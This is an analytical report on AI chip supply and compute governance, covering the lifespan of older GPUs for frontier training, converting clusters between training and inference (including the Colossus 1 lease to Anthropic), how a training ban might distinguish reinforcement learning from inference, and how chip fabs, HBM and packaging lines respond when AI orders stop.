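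Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. A 140-megawatt site, for example, can power either 100,000 H100s or 175,000 A100s, and the A100s would take 53 days to do what the H100s do in 29. A site without spare power cannot avoid this delay by adding chips.

Chips reach a hard limit on their usefulness for frontier training when several of these shortfalls add up. If an owner has too few chips on one network, or too little power to run them, a large enough training run would take years, and a better method or chip would probably make the model obsolete before it was finished.

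### Mixing old and new chips

An owner with too few new chips might try to add old ones to the same run. In ordinary training, all the chips work in step, so the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. If a developer adds 10,000 A100s to 10,000 H100s and gives every chip the same amount of work, the combined cluster is a third slower than the H100s alone. Giving each A100 a third as much work as an H100 makes the cluster a third faster than the H100s alone.

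*HexiSeq* (2026), a paper on training with long texts, points out that chip generations differ in memory size and in how quickly a chip can read its memory, as well as in speed. This complicates dividing the work by speed, because a share that suits an A100's speed might not fit in its memory.

Researchers have trained models on small clusters that mix chips from different makers. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that a mixed cluster reached up to 98 percent of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system when training models with seven or eight billion parameters. In *HetCCL* (2026), two Nvidia servers and two from another maker together trained an eight-billion-parameter model 56 percent faster than two Nvidia servers alone. The paper does not name the other maker, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall from double the speed came from slower chips and how much from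 poor coordination.

Tests that mix chip generations are also small. *HARP* (2025) used 32 A100s and 32 V100s for models of up to 39 billion parameters. *ETH* (2026) used models of up to 175 billion parameters and clusters of up to 128 servers, each with at most eight chips. A frontier run uses about a hundred times as many chips as the largest of these clusters.

Google DeepMind has a method that avoids much of the waiting. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model and periodically merges its changes with the others'. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a run with eight learners, half on Google's TPU v6e and half on the older v5p. The slowest learner was naturally 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers deliberately added another 10 percent of variation. The chips did useful work 84 percent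 of the time when each merge had to wait for all eight learners, and all of the time when a merge could go ahead with only one.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that mixing hardware generations did not slow training. In a separate test, it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over low-bandwidth connections, so the learners do not need to be close together. According to NeuronFeed, a technology news site, models trained by the new method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training.

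This is the most promising evidence that a developer could combine old clusters after an interruption, but the runs were tiny. The mixed-generation model had two billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens (word fragments). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Each learner also has to hold a whole copy of the model, so for a frontier model every learner would have to be a large cluster.

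Epoch AI's study includes four cases in which frontier developers used more than one chip design to train a single model, though they may have used the chips at different stages rather than together.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, is probably easier to spread over old chips. Denain and Wu note that it consists largely of inference, because the model generates many attempts at each task. Separate groups of old chips can generate these attempts while newer chips update the model. This stage can matter a lot. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical results from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of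 capabilities.

### Crowded out by newer chips

How long past chips stayed useful for frontier training mostly reflects how fast the industry was growing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, supplied 87 percent of the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips at the end of 2022 and 21 percent two years later. Over the same period, the combined speed of Ampere chips rose slightly, from 7.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Their share fell because the next generation, which includes the H100, grew from almost nothing to 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

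These totals are estimates that subtract an assumed number of retired chips, but they show that chip failure had little to do with the decline in rank. Running together at 40 percent of their peak speed, all the Ampere chips remaining in late 2024 would have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half days. Nobody could have done this in practice, because the chips were scattered among many owners.

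The largest training runs grew even faster than the stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a frontier run becomes 220 to 530 times larger over 3.9 years. To keep up, the owner of an old cluster would have had to buy hundreds of times more chips of the same design or train on the old ones for decades. Developers bought newer chips instead. In the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by about 60 percent a year.

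Epoch AI's figures for less advanced models also suggest that old chips dropped out of frontier training for reasons other than losing the ability to train models. When Epoch AI repeated its analysis for all the notable models in its database, rather than just the ten largest, the longest lifespan for a modern chip rose from 4.5 to 6.5 years. At least one design therefore kept training notable models for two years longer than any modern design had trained frontier models. But the median lifespan was only 2.1 years, because the wider group brings in designs that few developers ever used.

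During an interruption, a chip's age would no longer indicate its rank. If frontier training stopped everywhere, no chip design would have a new frontier model after the last announcements. Seven months later, Epoch AI's exclusion rule would treat every design as retired, including chips released the month before. The rule is reasonable in a growing industry, but during a pause it would not show what the chips could do.

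If chip factories also closed, the newest chips' frontier lifespans would grow by roughly the length of the interruption, minus any time lost to failures and staff departures. If the factories kept making better chips, H100s might never train another top-ten model, even if a cluster of them could still repeat its largest training run from before the ban.

### How many old chips does a frontier run need?

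The overhang formula also gives a training run's duration, which is its total FLOP divided by N × s × u (the number of chips, the speed of each chip and their utilization). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40 percent utilization, and about 289 days on 10,000.

Forty percent is a fairly high utilization. For the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, and less for reinforcement learning. The table shows the same run at 40 and 15 percent.

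| H100s or equivalent | Days at 40 percent | Days at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 772 |
| 30,000 | 96 | 257 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 77 |
| 760,000 | 4 | 10 |

The last row shows the size of Meta's Prometheus, the largest single data center in late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The record was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has doubled about every seven months since. By the end of May 2026, more than 20 data centers on Epoch AI's list had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so a cluster that was the largest in 2024 was no longer unusual, even though it was as fast as before.

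A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can still produce a leading model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier, which he attributes to rapid progress in algorithms. According to the forum user backslashN, Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

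Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and 100,000 of them could train most of the Claude models of 2026 in one to three months each. Those 100,000 chips are about half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. Losing a tenth of the 100,000 would add only three days to a 29-day run.

Some of these models may not have been among the ten largest of their time, because Epoch AI ranks models by computing power, while Kaplan is describing their abilities. A chip at the end of its frontier lifespan could therefore still train one of the world's most capable models, if its owner has the latest algorithms.

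"Most" also allows exceptions. Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, which would take 100,000 H100s about 87 days, and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model planned for 2027, which would take the same chips well over a year. These are one outsider's estimates, and he had just lowered his earlier ones because of Kaplan's article. Other laboratories may also train larger models than Anthropic does.

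Before the final training run, developers need many smaller experiments to find out what to train. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, which are much smaller companies, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. If chip-hours follow the same proportions, a project built around a 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy between 35,000 and 83,000 H100s for a year. A developer that resumed work after an interruption might need fewer experiments if it had kept its old results and staff. The evidence that developers following the leaders save on experiments by building on earlier work is mixed, since the final-run share was much higher at MiniMax than at OpenAI but only slightly higher at Z.ai.

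Much larger runs would be harder to do on old chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, except GPT-5. A run 100 times larger than 10²⁶ FLOP would need 2.9 million H100s for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, and about 4 gigawatts of power. The stock contains enough chips for this, but no data center had even a third of that number in May 2026. A developer using old chips would have to spread the run across several sites, at a far larger scale than anyone has publicly tested.

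## Can training clusters be turned over to inference and back again?

A developer that stops training can usually use the same chips for inference within weeks. It can later switch them back to training if the cluster's network is still in place. Switching back costs more because by then customers are paying to use the chips.

### What each job needs from a chip

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so most AI chips can do either. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, a May 2026 announcement, mentions that the company trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

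Training and inference put different demands on memory. When a model answers a request, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's parameters from memory for each token. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so one H100 can write at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. That uses less than 1 percent of the chip's arithmetic speed. Operators get more out of the chip by answering many users together, since one read of the parameters can serve all of them. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it writes answers about 40 percent faster.

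Inference needs much less networking than training. Training a trillion-parameter model by the common method takes at least 200 H100s just to store the parameters and the values used to update them, and a frontier run links tens of thousands. For inference at one byte per parameter, the same model fits on two eight-chip servers, with some room left for users' conversations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run 6,250 such copies, which would never need to exchange data, and a broken chip would stop only one of them.

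### How to convert a cluster

Engineers first stop the training run and save the model's state. They divide the cluster into groups that can each hold one copy of a finished model, and often compress the parameters to 8 or 4 bits so that each copy needs fewer chips. They then replace the program that synchronizes all the chips with one that sends each request to a free group. The site may need a faster internet connection, and it needs barriers between customers' data. After testing the service, they move users to it gradually.

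Conversion is faster if the developer already has the necessary software. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a program that Anthropic uses to assign work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. Anthropic told investors that the program had taken years of significant investment to build. A company that had only trained models would need much longer to prepare, whatever chips it had.

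After the conversion to inference, most of the network between servers is little used. The network accounts for part of the roughly $15,000 per H100 that the owner of a 2023 cluster paid for everything except the chips. Leaving it in place costs little, but an owner short of cash might sell the switches and optical cables. The cluster would then need a new network before it could train a large model.

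Some chips also stand idle for part of the day because demand for inference rises and falls. Until May 2026, Anthropic cut some users' limits at peak hours. An operator with enough chips to meet peak demand can use the spare ones at other times for research or for batch jobs whose results aren't needed right away, such as labeling a large archive.

### Colossus 1

People in the industry often describe chips as moving from frontier training to inference and then to batch work as they age. Their reasoning is that training needs the largest clusters of the newest chips, while inference can run on smaller groups of older ones. The best-documented case of a cluster moving from training to inference is Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

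Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train its Grok models. Epoch AI estimates that it had 100,000 H100-equivalents that September, making it the world's largest AI data center, and about 280,000 by early 2026. Its chips are a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to TechInformed's *anthropic turns to spacex for claude capacity*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since acquired xAI. Epoch AI now lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

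Anthropic needed chips because demand had grown faster than it planned. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs drawing over 300 megawatts, within the month. It said the capacity would directly serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, and it doubled some of their usage limits the same day. The main purpose was therefore inference, although Anthropic also trains on Nvidia chips and may use part of the site for research.

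SpaceX's reasons are less clear. In a post quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Musk wrote that he was willing to lease the site because his company had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers and ran into communication delays and mismatched chips. All three accounts could be true. The delays and mismatched chips would hinder a training run spread across several sites, but they matter little for inference, where each copy of a model stays within a few servers.

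The terms changed within months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the two companies' filings.

| Filing | Monthly payment | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $1.25 billion, through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

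The June terms work out to $5.27 per GPU-hour for about 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. This is nearly twice the going rent for an H100, though many of the GPUs are newer than the H100. Under the October terms, Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion in total.

Colossus 1 fits the usual sequence only in part. It moved from training to inference in under two years, but its GB200s moved along with the older H100s, so age alone did not determine the switch. The SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that the agreements also gave Anthropic part of Colossus 2 while SpaceX was training Grok 5 there. New chips can go straight to inference when demand is high, since they usually produce each token more cheaply than old ones. There is better evidence for the later steps in the sequence. CoreWeave still rents out A100s, and Google keeps TPUs busy at seven or eight years old, long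 after developers stopped using either for the largest models.

### How the world's AI computing power is divided

By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the leading AI developers were using less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, when about 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 million | A guess of just under half of Google's running chips |
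| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | The company's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | A rival's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts, and one known site with 500,000 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | About 1 million | A guess of half of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Colossus 1 and 2, plus smaller sites |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least reliable, because both companies also use their chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show users, and Google rents many out. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5 percent of the world total.

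If other frontier developers divided their computing power as OpenAI did, frontier research and training used about 20 percent of the running chips. About 10 percent of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went to final training runs, and at that ratio final runs would use about 2 percent of the world's chips. A ban would therefore free about 2 to 20 percent of the chips from their current work, depending on whether it covered experiments as well as final runs.

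That share may be larger by now. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the computing power of the two largest independent developers kept growing a third faster than the world total, their share would double in two and a half years. A later ban would therefore push more chips into other work.

### Going back to training

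The user of a chip, rather than its owner, often decides what it does. A developer that rents chips for its own models can usually move them from inference to training without changing its lease. It can also stop serving most of its customers sooner than it could end a lease. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic is committed to paying for its computing power. Many of those commitments run for years, so Anthropic would still have much of its computing power when a ban ended.

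An owner that has rented out its cluster has to wait to get it back. SpaceX could not recover all the capacity it has leased to Anthropic until the end of May 2027 unless Anthropic agreed. In June 2026, SpaceX told US securities regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. But it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make redeployment sound easy. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter, more than a third of SpaceX's revenue for the period. When Anthropic gave up some of SpaceX's H200s in November, SpaceX offered them to new tenants instead of training on them.

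The income lost during a training run is large but affordable for a leading developer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. At $2.75 an hour, the chips could have earned $190 million in rent. If the final run accounts for a tenth of the project's chip time, the whole project uses about $2 billion worth. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, so a similar company with customers for all that capacity would give up at least $4 billion in sales. Developers already accept such losses. OpenAI, for example, kept about half its chips on research when it could have used them to serve more customers.

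The engineering work of returning a cluster to training need not take long. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 grew from 25,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in three weeks in 2024. Its chips were new and a large team was on site, but that team had to install equipment that a converted cluster would already have. If the network is intact, engineers mostly have to test the links, replace faulty ones and reload the training software, which might take days or weeks. If the owner has sold the switches or moved servers to other buildings, the work could take months.

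A developer that shifted half its chips to training would have less capacity to serve users, and would have to raise prices or bring back tighter usage limits. Anthropic could face the same shortage if its SpaceX capacity ends before its replacement arrives, a possibility Cape Fear Advisors (2026) raises in *Anthropic, Amended*.

### Reinforcement learning and the line a ban would draw

A ban on training has to distinguish training from inference, but reinforcement learning involves both. The model first generates attempts at practice tasks, such as programming problems, which is ordinary inference. A program or another model then scores the attempts, training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch.

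Writing the attempts can take up most of the chips' time. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose that the chips writing attempts reach 5 percent of peak speed, because they spend most of their time reading memory, and the chips updating the model reach 40 percent. Writing then takes 73 percent of the chip time if the model learns from every attempt, and more if the developer discards some.

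An inspector who looked only at the chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning could easily mistake them for chips serving customers, because both run copies of a model on small groups of chips. In training, however, the attempts and their scores go to another group of chips, which sends back new parameters every few minutes or hours. The inspector would need access to that traffic or to the developer's records to tell the difference. A FLOP limit has a similar problem, because the total depends on whether the law counts the computation used for attempts as well as for updates.

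Developers could also use a ban to prepare for later training without updating a large model. They could collect difficult tasks, have existing models attempt them, and save the successful answers as training data. These answers are less useful than fresh ones from the model in training, but they would still give developers a head start. A ban that covered this work would also have to restrict some inference, which would leave more chips idle.

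### Chips made for inference

A growing stock of specialized inference chips could limit how much computing power returns to training. In January 2026, Microsoft introduced Maia 200, a chip for inference in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. In April, Google announced two versions of its eighth TPU generation, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The 8i has plenty of high-bandwidth memory, so developers could probably train on it too, though at a higher cost.

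Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, announced in March 2026, would be much harder to use for training. Each chip stores its share of the model in about 500 megabytes of very fast memory on the processor itself and has no high-bandwidth memory. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes, so eight racks could hold a trillion-parameter model for inference. Holding the same model for training by the common method would take 125 racks, or 32,000 chips, compared with 200 H100s.

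Shipment figures for such chips are scarce because Microsoft, Google and Nvidia do not regularly publish sales by model. The chips were probably a small part of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that the five leading developers relied mostly on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips. Its estimate excludes Meta's in-house MTIA chips, which Meta uses mainly to run its recommendation systems, because Meta had relatively few of them.

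The mix of chips could change quickly while the stock is growing 2.6-fold a year. If inference-only chips supplied a third of the computing power added in one year, they would make up about a fifth of the total by the end of it. Even so, they would have to become very common to shrink the overhang much. It would be 0.1 orders of magnitude smaller if they were a fifth of the stock, and 0.3 smaller if they were half. They could also help with reinforcement learning by generating attempts while other chips update the model, as Microsoft planned to do with Maia 200.

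### Would a ban on training leave chips idle?

A ban on frontier training alone would probably leave few chips idle for long. Most already do other work, and the rest could be switched to it within weeks. Developers would have a strong reason to keep using them, since they would owe the rent anyway. Anthropic alone has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini, though some of that is conditional.

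Chips would stand idle if demand for inference fell at the same time, for example because customers spent less on models that had stopped improving. But a ban would also stop rivals from releasing better models, which would help developers keep customers for their existing models.

Chips switched to inference still count toward the overhang, because their users could return most of them to training once the ban ended. But they would keep wearing out. At the plausible failure rates of 1 to 4 percent a year for heavily used chips, a cluster used for inference throughout a five-year ban would lose between 5 and 18 percent of its chips. Inference may wear chips somewhat less than training does, since they often draw less power while waiting for memory, but daily swings in demand also heat and cool them more often. It is unclear which effect is larger, because the published failure records come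 mainly from training and research clusters.

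## What happens to chip factories and packaging lines when AI orders stop?

If AI companies stopped ordering chips, TSMC could make phone and PC processors on the same machines, and memory makers could go back to making ordinary memory. Many packaging lines would sit idle because few other products need them. Output could recover in about a year if owners had kept their equipment and staff, but building a new factory and bringing it up to full production takes three to five years.

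### From wafer to server

An AI chip's processor and memory are made in separate factories. TSMC prints the processors on silicon wafers, mostly with its 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes (the names refer to generations of technology, not measurements). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron print memory chips on other wafers, then stack and connect them to make HBM. In TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, machines mount the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, then attach that layer to a small circuit board. Manufacturers such as Foxconn build the finished chips into servers. A wafer typically spends three to four months in the processor factory, and packaging, testing and assembly take about two more.

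AI's share of production varies widely between these stages. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers.

| Stage | AI designers' share in 2025 | Other products | Time to switch away | Time to switch back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
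| Processor wafers | About 12 percent | Phone, PC, server and network chips | 3 to 4 months with a finished design | 3 to 4 months |
| HBM | Over 90 percent | Ordinary memory | 3 to 4 months | 6 to 9 months |
| CoWoS packaging | Over 90 percent | Some server and network chips | A few months, if there are buyers | 1 to 3 months if the tools are still there |
| Server assembly | No reliable figure | Ordinary servers | Weeks | Weeks to months |

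The switching times are rough estimates for equipment in working order. They run from the decision to switch until the first finished products, and don't include any wait for another customer's orders to end.

Server assembly is the easiest stage to switch, because workers mostly fit boards, cables and cooling parts together and test the result. But the newest AI racks need test stations with liquid cooling and very large power supplies, and these stations would have little use for ordinary servers.

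### Processor wafers have other buyers

The machines in a processor factory can print any pattern that suits the process. To change products, TSMC needs a finished design and a set of masks, the stencils that carry the pattern. A company without a design would be slow to use the free capacity. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that preparing for an advanced process takes two to three years and raising production takes another one to two. Apple and other phone and PC companies already have chips in production, so TSMC could start extra wafers for them immediately.

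TSMC's 3-nanometer lines serve phones, AI, cars and the bottom layer of some HBM stacks, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work. It already moves capacity between customers as their orders change. For example, Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's chip design subsidiary received more 3-nanometer capacity after expanding its AI chip projects.

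The harder part would be finding enough buyers. TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a transcript published by Wallstreetcn. Phone chips brought in 21 percent of that, and high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, PC, server and network chips, brought in 68 percent. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If their share were still only 18 percent, phone chip sales would have to rise by 86 percent to replace that revenue, and the accelerators' share has probably grown since 2025.

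If AI orders stopped, phone makers could not suddenly sell enough extra phones to fill the idle capacity. In 2026, high memory prices were already hurting sales of cheaper models. Memory would become cheaper without AI orders, which would help phone and PC sales, but some of TSMC's lines would probably still run below capacity. TSMC's lines have done so before without closing. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates that AI used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer production in 2023, when these lines reportedly ran at times at as little as 70 percent of capacity.

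### HBM and ordinary memory compete for wafers

The chips in an HBM stack are a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, and memory makers print them on the same kinds of machines as ordinary DRAM. For HBM they also drill thousands of vertical connections through each chip, grind the chips thin and bond them into a stack. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers. HBM chips are larger for their capacity, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack.

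When a company moves a wafer to HBM, it gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. By common industry estimates, HBM takes roughly a fifth of all DRAM wafers. If memory makers moved all of them back, output of ordinary memory would rise by about a quarter, which would be enough to crash the price in a normal year.

In 2026, memory makers had already begun to shift some capacity from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, although AI demand was still growing. They had put so much capacity into HBM that ordinary DRAM ran short, and the Korean report *범용D램 공급난 내년 지속… 삼전닉스 가격협상력 커진다* (박, 2026) describes forecasts that the shortage will last into 2027. Ordinary DRAM then became almost as profitable as HBM. In June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK Hynix was converting lines to the next generation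 of HBM more slowly and giving more capacity to ordinary DRAM. By July, both SK Hynix and Samsung were reportedly putting their flexible capacity into DDR5 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). They kept making the HBM they had promised to customers.

SK Hynix had a reason to change course, because its focus on HBM had slowed its ordinary DRAM business while Samsung and Micron gained more from rising DRAM prices (Han, 2026, *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share*). These press reports don't give wafer counts, so the size of the shift is unknown. But they suggest that a change in profit margins can move memory capacity within months, and that contracts slow the move. Micron, for instance, had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025.

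Moving back to HBM is slower because a stack takes more than half a year to make, from first wafer to finished product. The machines that bond the stacks have little use in ordinary memory, so they would sit idle until then or be sold. A new product also needs the customer's approval. Samsung announced its 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024, but Nvidia reportedly did not approve it until September 2025. A company restarting a product that Nvidia had already approved should need much less time.

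### Why packaging lines are the most specialized

CoWoS suits chips that need several pieces of silicon and very fast memory side by side. A phone processor is small and usually has its memory stacked on top, so a phone maker has no reason to pay for a large, expensive CoWoS package. Idle CoWoS lines would therefore attract far fewer new customers than idle processor lines.

Server processors are the main alternative to AI chips for packaging lines. TSMC gives AI accelerators priority on its full CoWoS lines, so makers of server processors are turning to similar lines at the packaging companies ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). If AI orders fell, TSMC could take some of these customers back, leaving its competitors with the empty lines. However, an AI slump would also reduce demand for server processors, because much of the new demand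 comes from AI. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 because AI agents need more processors.

The amount of equipment that could sit idle is growing quickly. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report, puts TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

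TSMC could survive the loss of its packaging business, which brought in slightly over 10 percent of its revenue in 2025 and which the company expected to bring in a low-teens percentage in 2026. It could afford to maintain idle lines for a while, but a smaller packaging company that had borrowed to build its lines might have to sell the machines.

### The car-chip shortage

In 2020, carmakers learned that factory capacity can be hard to win back. They closed plants that spring because of the pandemic and canceled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to laptops and other electronics, which were selling more because people were working from home. TSMC's car-chip customers kept cutting orders into the third quarter, then suddenly wanted more in the fourth.

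By then the factories were full. Carmakers had to halt production lines because they lacked chips that often cost only a few dollars each. The research firm S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage prevented the production of more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and about 3 million in 2022. TSMC moved capacity back and planned to make nearly 60 percent more microcontrollers (small control chips) in 2021 than in 2020. The shortage continued anyway, partly because worried customers ordered more than they needed and because most car chips were made with older processes that few companies were investing in. A fire at a factory in Japan and a winter storm in Texas made the shortage worse.

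AI companies would probably do better than carmakers did. Car chips brought in only about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2020, so carmakers had little bargaining power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* argues that AI chip designers can increase their share of processor wafers by outbidding other customers. After a financial crash, though, they might not have the money.

### The memory downturn of 2022 and 2023

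Memory makers cut back when PC and phone sales fell after the pandemic. In October 2022, SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Micron started about 20 percent fewer wafers from November, later increased the cut to nearly 30 percent, and reduced its staff by about 15 percent. Samsung waited until April 2023 to cut production, when its quarterly operating profit had fallen by 96 percent.

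DRAM prices began to recover in late 2023, about a year after the first cuts, and the makers then rebuilt capacity for AI. They could quickly run more wafers through factories that had stayed open, but making up for postponed construction took much longer. SK Hynix started work on its M15X factory in late 2022, paused it in 2023 and resumed in April 2024, with HBM as the main product. It opened the first clean room (the dust-free hall for the machines) in October 2025. Samsung stopped building its P5 factory in early 2024, and when it resumed in late 2025, it expected production to begin in 2028.

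Lost investment of this kind probably contributed to the shortage of 2026, although AI demand was the main cause. Samsung and SK Hynix expect the shortage to persist because new factories are increasingly complex and slow to bring into production, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*. But some investors fear that the new factories will create a glut by 2028, according to Wang (2026) in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. If that happens, memory makers might cut back again even without an interruption to AI.

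### What owners do with unused factories

Owners usually keep a factory running at a lower rate for as long as they can. The air filters, vacuum pumps and supplies of pure water and gas must run even when few wafers pass through, because dust and moisture would otherwise contaminate the machines. Engineers call this keeping the tools warm. It is expensive, but it means production can rise again within weeks. During the financial crisis, TSMC's revenue fell to NT$39.5 billion in the first quarter of 2009, less than half its level a year earlier, and rose to NT$74.2 billion the next quarter.

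A sudden shutdown does more damage, and a factory that has lost its tools takes years to return.

| Factory | What happened | Time to recover or start production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | Earthquake in April 2024 | A few days |
| Samsung, Texas | Power cut in February 2021 | About six weeks |
| Renesas, Japan | Fire in March 2021 | About three months to full capacity |
| Texas Instruments, Utah | Bought a memory factory in October 2021 and converted it to other chips | 14 months |
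| Intel Fab 42, Arizona | Finished the building around 2013 but left it without tools; decided to equip it in February 2017 | More than three and a half years |
| A new TSMC factory | Construction from the start | Two to three years, plus one to two to raise production |

TSMC can sometimes build faster on a site it already uses. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometer factory at its Tainan site, with production due in the first half of 2028.

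Mothballing machines is cheaper than keeping them on standby. Technicians drain the pipes, clean the machines, fill them with dry nitrogen and seal them. When the factory restarts, they have to recalibrate every machine before it can make good chips again. If the industry has moved to newer processes by then, the owner may prefer to sell the machines or use the space for something else. TSMC is closing two older factories in Taiwan for this reason and plans to use the space to support advanced production.

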